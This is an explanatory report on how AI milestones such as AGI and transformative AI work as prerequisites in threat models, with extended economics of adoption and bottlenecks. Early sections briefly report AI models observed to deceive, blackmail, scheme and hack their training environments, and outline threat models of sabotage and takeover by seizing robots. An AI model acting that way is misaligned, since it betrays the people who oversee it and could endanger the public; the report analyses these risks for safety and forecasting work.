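# Impact-defined and capability-defined AI milestones as prerequisites in threat models

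## What are the two kinds of milestone, and what is a threat-model prerequisite?

An AI milestone is a stated condition that people treat as marking a stage in AI development. Researchers forecast the dates of milestones, companies have written them into contracts, and at least one developer has tied a safety promise to one. The two kinds are impact-defined milestones, which AI reaches when it has, or would have, a stated effect on the world, and capability-defined milestones, which a system reaches when it can perform stated tasks under stated conditions.

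Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a capability-defined milestone, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Transformative AI (TAI), an impact-defined milestone, is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, by plex, Yaakov T and Worley on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, distinguishes AGI, which refers to capabilities that a system may have, from TAI, which refers to the effects the system would have on humanity through the economy, state power and international security.

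People use both terms in discussions of catastrophe to name the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Whether either term correctly marks that point depends on what a system would need to be able to do before a particular catastrophe became possible.

### Misalignment, threat models and prerequisites

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers train modern systems rather than write them line by line. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that training is closer to growing something than to building it. He says researchers have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail, scheme, and cheat by hacking the software environment.

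People disagree about how likely serious misalignment is. One old argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that has learned to pursue many goals will learn to seek power. Amodei thinks this argument rests on hidden assumptions, above all that a model pursues a single narrow goal. He accepts a weaker version, in which models behave unpredictably, some of their odd behavior will be coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive. We can identify prerequisites without settling this dispute, by assuming a system is misaligned and working out what else must be true before it can do a particular harm.

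A threat model is a causal account of how an AI system could bring about a stated harm. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a short example in *AGI*, its briefing on definitions. In that example, AGI systems that automate major corporate, military or governmental functions would have access to power and resources, and could misuse them for sabotage if they were misaligned. This threat model has three prerequisites, or conditions that must hold before the harm can occur: the system can do the work, institutions have handed over the work and the access it requires, and the system's aims differ from theirs. Only the ability to do the work is a capability. The handover is a decision people make, and the system's aims come from training.

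A prerequisite is a necessary condition, meaning the harm cannot happen without it, whereas a sufficient condition guarantees the harm. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for fire but not sufficient. If AGI is necessary for some harm, that harm cannot happen until AGI arrives. If AGI is sufficient but not necessary, its absence does not rule the harm out, because a weaker system might cause the same harm another way. METR expects that its risk scenarios could emerge from pre-AGI systems to lesser degrees, so on its account AGI is not a prerequisite for the lesser versions.

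A prerequisite in one threat model may also not be needed in another, so a claim that "catastrophe requires X" is incomplete unless it specifies the route to catastrophe. Amodei argues that an AI without a body could still take over the world by seizing existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or by speeding up the research that produces new ones. He also doubts that control requires a physical presence at all. If he is right, a body is a prerequisite in only some accounts of an AI takeover.

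### One model in two countries

Suppose two countries obtain identical copies of a new model. In the first, firms, hospitals and ministries use it, and output rises over several years. The second bans its use, and its economy carries on as before. The two copies would get the same score on any test because their capabilities are equal, but their effects differ.

By an impact-defined milestone that counts realized impact, the effect AI has already had, the first country has reached the milestone and the second has not, although nothing about the model differs. Potential impact, the effect AI would have if people adopted it to a stated extent, comes out the same for both copies, but only because an assumption about adoption has entered the definition. (Which of these readings "transformative" carries is a question in its own right.)

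The banning country has real parallels. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei writes that regulation or misplaced fear has substantially reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although these technologies work well. Effects can also be held back without a ban. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Patel in *Satya Nadella* that the real issue in deploying AI is "change management or process change", which means organizations have to rearrange how they work.

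Suppose the model is misaligned and one copy runs in the banning country, in a government laboratory that the law exempts. A harm that requires only a running copy and an internet connection is as possible there as anywhere, but one that requires access to the power grid's control room is possible only in the country whose grid operator has installed the model. The ban has changed the model's affordances, which are the tools, permissions, money and access that people give a system. This removes some threats but not others, and nobody could tell which from the two countries' growth figures.

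Very different systems can also produce the same effect. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and listed several kinds of system that would qualify. They included AI that could do the work of human scientists on some other world-changing technology, AI that could perform the majority of the full-time jobs of 2016 at roughly human cost, and AI-centric technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. He wanted an inclusive term because he was asking how much AI might matter as a cause for philanthropy, and how the effect comes about is secondary to that question. It is central to a threat model, because an automated chemist and a surveillance network might both transform society but would pose very different dangers.

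### Eight definitions

The table below sorts eight well-known definitions. Most of the wording comes from the people or organizations that proposed them, including OpenAI in its 2018 charter. The other three definitions come from secondary sources. Karnofsky quotes an older wording of "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers. The Levels of AGI, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, follow the account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The profit test comes from a 2024 description of investor documents by the news outlet The Information, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

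| Milestone | Source | What counts as reaching it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky | AI precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Impact (his longer version adds capabilities) |
| 10% growth | Patel, quoting Nadella | The world economy grows at 10% | Impact, realized |
| $100 billion profit test | Willison | OpenAI's systems have the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Impact, potential |
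| AGI, charter definition | OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Mixed |
| AGI, working definition | METR | AI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects | Mixed |
| High-level machine intelligence | Karnofsky | A system can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person | Capability |
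| Levels of AGI | Scientific American | A system earns a grade, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", for its performance against people on a wide range of tasks | Capability |
| Powerful AI | Amodei | A model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works alone for days or weeks | Capability |

Some of these classifications are debatable. METR contrasts definitions that focus on economic effects with definitions like the charter's, which would make the charter's a capability definition. But the market decides which work is economically valuable, and it may value a task less if AI makes it cheap, so the tasks the definition covers can change. METR's word "automates" could mean either that a system can do the work or that it already does. The profit test is also hard to classify. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the $100 billion was added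 to a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, which would make the test a mixed definition.

Nadella has a decent argument for impact-defined milestones. A company that announces it has reached AGI is judging its own work, which he calls "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Growth in the world economy is much harder to fake, and statisticians outside the industry would measure it. His well-known growth figure is less firm than it seems, since he also mentioned 7% and 5% in the same answer. However, he was concerned with whether AI creates enough value to justify what companies spend on it, not with whether a system is dangerous.

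Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI show how hard it is to make a contract depend on a milestone. Under their partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end when AGI arrived. Willison remarks that such a contract needs something more concrete than the charter's wording, and the parties reportedly settled on the profit figure. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 the two companies dropped the AGI milestone, and payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the words of OpenAI (2026). *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who described the bargain as giving up exclusivity "in return for certainty". One day before the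 revised deal, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

A sum of money is at least a number, but it gives almost no information about the system. A popular, harmless product might earn $100 billion, and a model that is good at breaking into computers might earn nothing.

Capability definitions can be just as hard to apply. The DeepMind researchers graded systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, but according to Scientific American, their paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison.

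### Four tests for a usable prerequisite

A milestone can be useful to investors or forecasters without being useful as a prerequisite. The four tests below are this report's own, not a published standard.

1. The condition is about the system. It concerns what the system can do, and with which affordances, and not what happens to society afterwards.
2. Someone can check it before the harm. A condition that only hindsight can confirm may be true and still give no warning.
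3. It is independent of the harm. "Able to cause a catastrophe" is certainly a prerequisite for causing one, but it adds no information.
4. The threat really needs it. If the harm could happen without the condition, by the route in the threat model, then the condition is not a prerequisite, however impressive it may be.

Ten percent growth fails the first test outright but satisfies the third, since growth is not itself a catastrophe. The short definition of TAI also fails the first test. If it refers to realized impact, it fails the second too, because a transition on that scale becomes clear only once it is well under way.

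"Powerful AI" does far better on the first test but has trouble with the fourth. Amodei calls it the level of AI that raises civilizational concerns for him, and he thinks a datacenter full of such systems would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. That is close to claiming that powerful AI is sufficient for a threat, but it doesn't show that every capability in the definition is necessary. The definition includes the ability to write extremely good novels, for example, which designing a pathogen doesn't require.

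A milestone that requires a long list of abilities isn't reached until the last of them arrives. If a threat requires only some of those abilities, they will all be in place no later than the milestone and possibly years before it. Broad definitions of AGI all have this weakness. Karnofsky partly recognized it in 2016, when he allowed that a system could be transformative while exceeding people in only a few domains. Impact-defined milestones that count realized impact add a further delay because people take time to adopt the system.

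### A deadline that comes too late

The order in which milestones arrive matters because people plan around them. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The commitment is meant to prevent a late race that leaves no time for precautions. But the trigger depends on a forecast of AGI as the charter defines it, so if a narrower system were already dangerous, OpenAI could keep racing without breaking its commitment.

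Tying the precautions to economic effects would widen the gap. Suppose a developer's model acquires the abilities needed for some serious harm in the spring. The developer uses it in-house until winter, and its customers then take two years to reorganize around it. A safety team that aimed to have its safeguards ready when growth picked up would meet its deadline, but more than two years after the model acquired those abilities.

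In theory, this cannot happen with a true prerequisite, which by definition holds before the harm is possible. But someone still has to notice that it holds, so the second test matters as much as the fourth.

A milestone can also come much too early to be a useful warning, just as the presence of oxygen, a prerequisite for fire, doesn't mean that a fire is likely. Amodei expects that much stronger government action may eventually be warranted, but only given stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about that danger to write rules against it. A milestone that systems reached years before they could do any serious harm would provide neither.

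## Does "transformative" mean what AI has done or what it could do?

People disagree about when AI counts as "transformative". Some apply the term to AI that has already had a transformative impact, and others to AI that could have one. A third reading, called the locked-in reading, requires only that the change has become inevitable.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky gives a rough definition of transformative AI and a detailed one. The rough one, Definition 1, is AI that "precipitates" a transition. To precipitate a transition is to set it off, so a model that sits unused on a server doesn't meet this definition. But the definition doesn't settle when AI counts as transformative, because the cause of a transition is in place before the transition is complete.

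Under Definition 2, AI is transformative if it fits any one of three descriptions: automated scientists, automated workers, or AI-centric technology such as surveillance. Karnofsky stresses that the automated scientists *could* work unaided, though they might make faster progress alongside people. But the technology they develop must be one that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition, which nobody could check until the transition had happened. AI-centric technology qualifies only if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition itself.

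The jobs criterion is the only one that doesn't mention a transition. AI meets it if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of world wages that year. In principle, an examiner could finish testing a system on these tasks before any employer had bought it.

The year in this criterion matters because the share of human tasks a machine can do depends on what people are doing at the time. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) make this point in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and add that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. Fixing the list of tasks at 2016 keeps the criterion from changing as work changes. But by the time a system meets it, some of those tasks may earn a much smaller share of wages, and the criterion doesn't count work that nobody did in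 2016.

Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. An AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 would meet Definition 2 even if every government banned it and it caused no transition. Tools that made human scientists vastly more productive might set off a transition, and so meet Definition 1, even if they could do nothing unaided. Karnofsky thinks anything that meets Definition 2 would quite likely meet Definition 1, but that is a prediction about how people will respond to the technology, and someone who doubts it can't treat the definitions as interchangeable. He forecasts at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, using Definition 2 where detail matters, so the forecast could come true through the jobs criterion while the world economy still looked ordinary.

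### Locked in by 1810

Luke Muehlhauser wrote a note for Open Philanthropy clarifying what the grantmaker meant by "transformative". His main concern was that people took it to mean a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far smaller. To show the scale intended, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. In his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars.

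According to a footnote, Open Philanthropy thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on that scale by the end of its forecast period, but it did not necessarily expect the impact to have happened by then. Muehlhauser compares this to 1810, when the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed although most of it still lay ahead.

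On this reading, the milestone falls between invention and effect. A prototype isn't enough if people could still shelve it, but the milestone can be reached before incomes rise. It is hard to tell when that has happened. Someone in 1810 would have needed to know what the factories would lead to and that no war, ban or shortage could stop it. Later events can only refute such a claim. If the transition had never come, the claim would have been false, but the fact that it came doesn't show whether it was already inevitable in 1810 or still depended on luck long afterwards.

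*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) also discusses lock-in, in a sense that is easier to apply. It calls a change practically irreversible if, once the change has occurred, even a group with the will, knowledge and resources could not reverse it. Electricity qualifies, because getting rid of it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. The QWERTY keyboard is a harmless case of lock-in. It was patented in 1878 and is still standard, although people now commonly think it a poor arrangement. Muehlhauser's footnote is about a change that has mostly not happened but that nobody can prevent, which is much harder to establish than that nobody can undo a change that has already happened.

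### Cotra's adoption clause

To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra (2020) needed a more definite standard. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report she wrote at Open Philanthropy, she started from the growth of world output, which rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. By analogy with that tenfold acceleration, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth is now 2% to 3% a year, so it would have to reach 20% to 30%. In an interview with the podcaster Filan (2021), she expressed the same standard as a doubling time, saying that the economy now doubles about every 25 years and would then double every two and a half.

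Because of the assumption about use, slow adoption doesn't delay Cotra's milestone. Firms may take years to hear about a tool, trust it and rearrange their work around it, but the milestone is reached as soon as the software exists.

Many other conditions still count, because profit depends on them. The same model may be worth using for a tenth of a firm's work at one price of computing and for half of it at a lower price. The law also matters, at least on a natural reading of the clause. If a hospital would be fined more for using a model than it would save on labor, using the model is not profitable, so a worldwide ban could make the same software less transformative. Equipment matters too. A model that can direct every movement in a warehouse saves little until the warehouse has robots to carry the boxes, and the owner has to weigh the price of the robots against the savings.

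So the definition describes software in a particular economy, with particular wages, laws and machines. Cotra made a similar point to Filan, describing a transformative model as one that would double the economy within a couple of years, and keep accelerating it, if dropped into the world of that day.

To produce a date, Cotra used a proxy, the time when it would become affordable to train a single model that would cause such a transition if many copies ran everywhere. She pictured something close to a "virtual human", able to do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the worker. She thought this sufficient but not quite necessary. Several specialized models might cause the transition sooner, and shortages of data or training environments might delay it. Filan objected that defining the milestone by its impact leaves open what the program does, which might make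 it hard to know what one is forecasting. Cotra accepted this as a drawback but said the definition isolated what Open Philanthropy cared about and avoided debates over whether a machine can love.

The definition also affects how people grade Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the headline prediction of Bio Anchors as an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s, and judges that date no longer plausible. But Cotra was forecasting transformative AI. Someone who defines that as AI that brings economic growth of 20% or 30% a year could agree that AGI will come much earlier and still defend a date near 2050 for transformative AI.

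### Would, could and "readily"

"Potential" can mean two things. In Cotra's definition, the software *would* have the effect if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make the weaker claim that AI *could* have the effect, and they stress the word "potential" because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will bring about. They found that earlier writers also disagreed. Allan Dafoe wrote of AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", while Michael Horowitz's definition doesn't mention impact and covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

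"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" proposes a scale with three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could cause practically irreversible change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war. Transformative AI could do the same across most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could cause change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is the level Karnofsky calls transformative.

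The lowest level, narrowly transformative AI, is very easy to reach. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI of their day in surveillance or autonomous weapons could plausibly change those domains permanently, without any further technical advance. If they were right, narrowly transformative AI already existed. In their view, whether surveillance would have this effect depended more on politics than on technology. They also warned that the levels need not arrive in order, since a sudden technical advance could bring radical change without smaller changes as warning signs.

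In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. By his definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflow, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. To readily *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to run copies in place of all the people who do it. Davidson assumes that organizations are willing to change, but not that they can do so immediately. His definition excludes a hospital that would need five years to rebuild its records before it could use a model, though Cotra's clause might include it.

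AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about when they expect AI milestones, goes further. It asks when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. But because the machines must be cheaper than workers, the answer still depends on the cost of computing and the level of wages.

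Economists define transformative AI sometimes by its effects and sometimes by its capabilities. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, say AI may be transformative in that it may end stable growth in output per person, the stable share of income going to labor, or both. AI could therefore be transformative by shifting income from workers to owners, even if growth didn't change. A newer abstract of the review starts instead from systems that can automate essentially all work, and concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people and thereby, "if implemented", fully automate labor. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative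 AI*, a volume of conference papers from 2025, report that they told contributors to assume the technology exists and work out what follows. This approach is clearer because it assumes the capability and treats the impact as a conclusion that other economists can dispute.

Some definitions rely on measured growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention thresholds for annual growth in output or productivity, including output growth of at least 30% a year, but they doubt that any single point on any indicator marks a sharp boundary. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly defines growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the previous peak excludes recoveries. If output fell from $100 trillion to $70 trillion and then rebounded to $95 trillion the next year, it would have grown by 36% without meeting the definition.

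### A model that could do 60% of the work and does 3%

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, tasks that accounted for 60% of the world's wages in 2016, but employers use it only for tasks that accounted for 3%.

By Davidson's rough arithmetic, world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labor, so 3% of the work is worth about $1.5 trillion a year and 60% is worth about $30 trillion. He counts cognitive tasks at their 2020 value, so his figures fit this example only loosely.

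| Standard | Does the model meet it? | When could someone check? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Definition 1 | Not yet, since no transition is under way | Once a transition is visible |
| Karnofsky, Definition 2 | Yes, because 60% is more than half of wages | When testers have tried the tasks |
| Locked in (Open Philanthropy) | Unknown | Only in hindsight, and then only to refute it |
| Tenfold growth if used wherever profitable (Cotra) | Depends on the price and on a growth model | Never directly, as it is a calculation |
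| Potential for radical change (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Probably | At once, but almost nothing could refute it |
| Any occupation, better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | No, since it isn't cheaper and can't do 40% of the work | When testers have tried the tasks |
| Every valuable task (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | No, however widely people use it | When testers have found one task it can't do |
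| World output above 130% of its peak (*Explosive growth from AI automation*) | No | After the year's statistics come out |

Cotra's standard gives the oddest result because of the phrase "at roughly human cost". A firm that pays as much for the model as it paid a clerk saves nothing and still has to reorganize. It might use the model where speed matters or where it can't find staff, and such uses might come to only 3% of the work. Employers would then already be using the model wherever it is profitable, so the assumption of profitable use would add nothing, and the potential impact would equal the realized impact. If the price then fell by 90%, the profitable uses might spread to most of the 60%, although the model would be no more capable. The jobs criterion in Definition 2 would count the model as transformative at either price.

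Even a cheap version might not make growth ten times faster. If Davidson's figures scale linearly, automating 60% of the work would add about 30% to world output. If that gain all came in one year, on top of ordinary growth, output would just pass the 130% mark, but growth might then return to normal, whereas Cotra had in mind an economy that keeps accelerating. Davidson suspects, however, that AI able to automate 50% of cognitive tasks may already have roughly transformative effects, and in his model automation also speeds up AI research. Much depends on how far the remaining 40% of tasks would hold back the rest.

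His word "readily" also makes the answer depend on why employers have stopped at 3%. If they could profitably make the changes in a year but haven't, the model can readily perform the full 60%. If the changes would take ten years, the figure is lower. If the world has enough chips for only a tenth of the necessary copies, the model can readily perform the tasks but can't readily automate them.

The chief advantage of the potential reading is that testers with access to the model could in principle confirm the 60% before anyone bought it. They would need a list of the world's paid tasks with their 2016 wages, and trials showing that the model could do each kind of task without help. Davidson concedes that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure in practice, and in his own report he infers it from sales. Estimates of the AI market then ran from $10 billion to $100 billion,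 which suggested to him that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. In the 60%/3% case, the same inference would underestimate the share by a factor of 20, because someone who saw AI doing $1.5 trillion worth of work would conclude that it could do only 3% of tasks.

Statisticians can check growth without access to any model, but they can't do it early. If employers took three years to reach the 3%, AI would be taking on extra work worth about 0.5% of world output each year, which is easy to miss beside ordinary growth of 2% to 3%. Measured productivity might not rise at first, either. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which firms first invest heavily in reorganization and know-how that statistics don't capture, and measured gains appear only afterwards. Some gains may never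 show up. Agrawal and colleagues summarize work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalized services. (The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a more basic objection to growth measures, which is that people may have lost the chance to reduce the risk before growth picks up.)

Lock-in is the hardest to verify. Two experts could agree completely on what the model can do and who uses it, yet disagree about whether a transition was inevitable because only one of them expects governments to step in.

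In the copy of his report hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Davidson also applies the gap between what AI could do and what it has done to "warning shots", incidents that would alert people to the danger of misaligned AI. People will see a warning shot some time after AI becomes able to cause one. The model in this example works in only a twentieth of the jobs it could do, so if it were misaligned, fewer people would have the chance to notice.

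## What stands between a capable system and an economic transformation?

A model that could do 60% of the world's paid work might do only 3% of it for many years. Manufacturers have to build robots for the physical work, and power companies and chipmakers have to supply the electricity and chips to run more copies of the model. Regulators and insurers have to allow its use in hospitals and courts, and firms have to reorganize around it. A delay in any of these steps can hold back most of the gain, because the tasks in an economy depend on one another. Economists call the lagging parts bottlenecks, or weak links.

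### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

An architect with a good AI model might draw ten times as many house plans, but a town with the same number of bricklayers won't get ten times as many houses. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When this elasticity is below 1, the scarce tasks limit output however plentiful the others become.

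Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. Let A be the amount of work that gets done on the automated half and B the amount on the other half, both equal to 1 before AI arrives. Output is then

1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

If AI raises A tenfold while B stays the same, output rises to 1/0.55, or 1.82 times its old level. If A grows without limit, 0.5/A approaches zero and output approaches twice its old level. Any increase in A beyond tenfold therefore adds less than a fifth of the original output. Spread over 20 years, the tenfold case adds about 3 percentage points of growth a year. That would roughly double the world's ordinary growth rate, far short of the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition.

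The ceiling is much lower when AI automates only a small part of the economy. If software accounted for 2% of all tasks, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by about 2%, to 1/0.98 times its original level.

Workers can loosen the constraint by changing jobs. If AI does the automated half without them and they all move to the other half, B doubles, and the tenfold case gives 3.33 instead of 1.82. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu) works out the limits for any share of tasks. If f is the share that AI can't do cheaply, then with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited automated work, output rises by a factor of 1/f if workers stay where they are and 1/f² if they move. The table applies these two formulas and adds the average yearly growth if the gain took 20 years.

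| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 4% to 7% |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 7% to 15% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 12% to 26% |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 26% to 58% |

These are ceilings, not forecasts, because no economy will have an unlimited supply of anything. They still show that most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which is why economists who agree about the first half can disagree widely about growth.

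The gain in output also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for substitution between capital and labor in the United States, which are only a rough guide to substitution between tasks. If half of tasks were automated and workers didn't move to other tasks, unlimited automated work would multiply output by 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.45 and by about 100 at 0.87. A tenfold increase in automated work would multiply output by 1.7 and 2.9 respectively. The elasticity therefore matters a great deal if AI work becomes practically free, but fairly little if AI work is plentiful but still limited by the supply of chips and electricity.

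### Robots, power and law

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical work, such as carrying cabinets into a kitchen that a model has planned, as a possible permanent bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the economy does ever more of the task or values each extra unit of it ever more highly. If computing power is limited, such tasks can keep people in work as long as automating them costs enough. If computing power is unlimited, the result requires at least one essential physical task that nobody can automate at any price, which is a strong assumption.

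Over the next decade or two, the cost of robots will probably matter more than whether any task is impossible. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2015 figure of about $100,000 for an industrial robot that does a job such as spot welding. They expect prices to fall as manufacturers gain experience, but they leave robots out of their own estimate of what an AI worker would cost. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI of how AI automation affects the economy, doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive tasks, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction is likely to be important because AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world.

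Even purely cognitive work by AI requires chips and the electricity to run them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. The figure is now out of date, and it rests on a guess about how much computation a human brain does. But it shows how a model could equal a human worker at every desk job and still replace only a small part of the world's workforce.

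Earth's energy and land set a distant limit. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the planet receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. How fast people can build is a tighter limit. China's economy grew at about 10% a year for a long period and about 15% in its best years, while explosive growth would require 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling China's best rate is plausible if AI helps with the building. However, China was catching up with countries that had already worked out what to build, and an economy at the frontier would have no example to copy.

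Law and liability act differently, because they can keep AI out of work that it already does well. A hospital that must answer for wrong diagnoses may pay a doctor to check every diagnosis the model makes, and the doctor's time then limits how many patients the hospital can treat. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes in its central case that AI can do 60% of tasks, but that the costs of verification, quality assurance, liability and integration keep firms from using it for a fifth of those, which leaves 48%. These figures are inputs to a simulation, not measurements. In the formula above, if workers stay put, the drop from 60% to 48% would cut the highest possible output from 2.5 times today's level to 1.9 times.

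*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls human verification the ultimate weak link. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the work of carrying out tasks, the 1% of essential human oversight prevents a singularity, in which growth heads toward infinity. That may be true, but an economy stuck at 100 times its present output, as in the table's last row, would still have been transformed by any standard.

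Governments could also restrict AI directly, by limiting large training runs or requiring human supervision in courtrooms. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up on the bans. This comparison works better for stopping the spread of a technology than for controlling its use at home, because a hospital can't hide an automated surgeon from its patients or insurer the way a smuggler could hide a blueprint.

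### Firms and what they have done so far

Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI to require the same kind of reorganization. But managers can't reorganize around a tool they don't know about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce far more and hide it from their managers. These employees finish early, while their firms keep the same staff and schedule.

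Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in the hours they use it. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of economic effect, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day.

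Radiology is Narayanan's best example against simple predictions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outdo them within five years. The profession now seems set to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at a particular skill. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, the bottleneck formula is incomplete, because it represents the economy only as a list of tasks.

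*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies on jobs, and the evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not closely tied to which firms had adopted generative AI. If employment of young workers is falling just as much at firms that don't use the technology, something else may be causing the decline.

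Estimates of AI's effect on productivity also vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thinks most tasks now exposed to AI are low in value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both.

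### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organizations learn to use those products. They think that methods can improve quickly, but that diffusion is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Firms have to train staff and change how they operate, and lawmakers have to write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for AI to be different from electricity, computing and the internet, which each took decades to spread through society.

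Narayanan and Kapoor add that growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3% a year, and that the period was extraordinary because growth continued for decades. For growth to accelerate, people would have to remove bottlenecks throughout the economy, and they think AI's supporters often misidentify these bottlenecks. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the production of new findings is the bottleneck in science. They also argue that steam power was not enough for an industrial revolution, because the Romans had it and did not industrialize.

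Slow adoption can also limit the technology itself. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to put it to work. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades. Developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but they couldn't get much of it until the cars were safe enough to drive there.

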